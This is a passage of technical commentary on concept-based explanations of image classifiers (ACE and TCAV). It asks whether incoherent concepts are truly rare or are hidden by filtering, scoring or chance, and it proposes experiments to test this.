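Dropping concepts that the network uses but people can't make sense of makes an explanation easier to read but less faithful. If splitting such a concept doesn't make it clearer, the experimenter can still report it without a name, along with its effect on accuracy.

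Incoherent concepts never reached ACE's top five, which suggests that such cases are rare, but ACE's filtering may have removed them before the ranking.

The TCAV score could also disadvantage incoherent concepts. If a concept's segments have nothing in common, its concept activation vector may depend mostly on which random images the segments were compared with. The scores then vary from one training run to the next, and the concept may fail the significance test even if the network relies on some of its segments. Ghorbani and colleagues show inconsistent concepts with low or no TCAV scores, but this would happen either if the network ignores those concepts or if TCAV can't measure them.

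A third possibility is that the incoherent concepts missed the top five by chance. The paper describes them as rare but gives no count. If every class had 25 concepts and coherence had no effect on the ranking, an incoherent concept would miss the top five 80% of the time. The probability that all of them would miss it is 33% for five such concepts and 11% for ten. The observation is strong evidence only if ACE found many more than ten incoherent concepts across the 100 classes.

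An experimenter could make incoherent concepts on purpose, for example by mixing segments from top-ranked concepts such as logos, wheels and windows. People wouldn't see such a mixture as one thing, but deleting its segments should still lower accuracy. If TCAV ranked these mixtures low, that would show that the score favours coherent concepts. Scoring all of ACE's clusters before filtering would show how many incoherent but important ones the filter removes.
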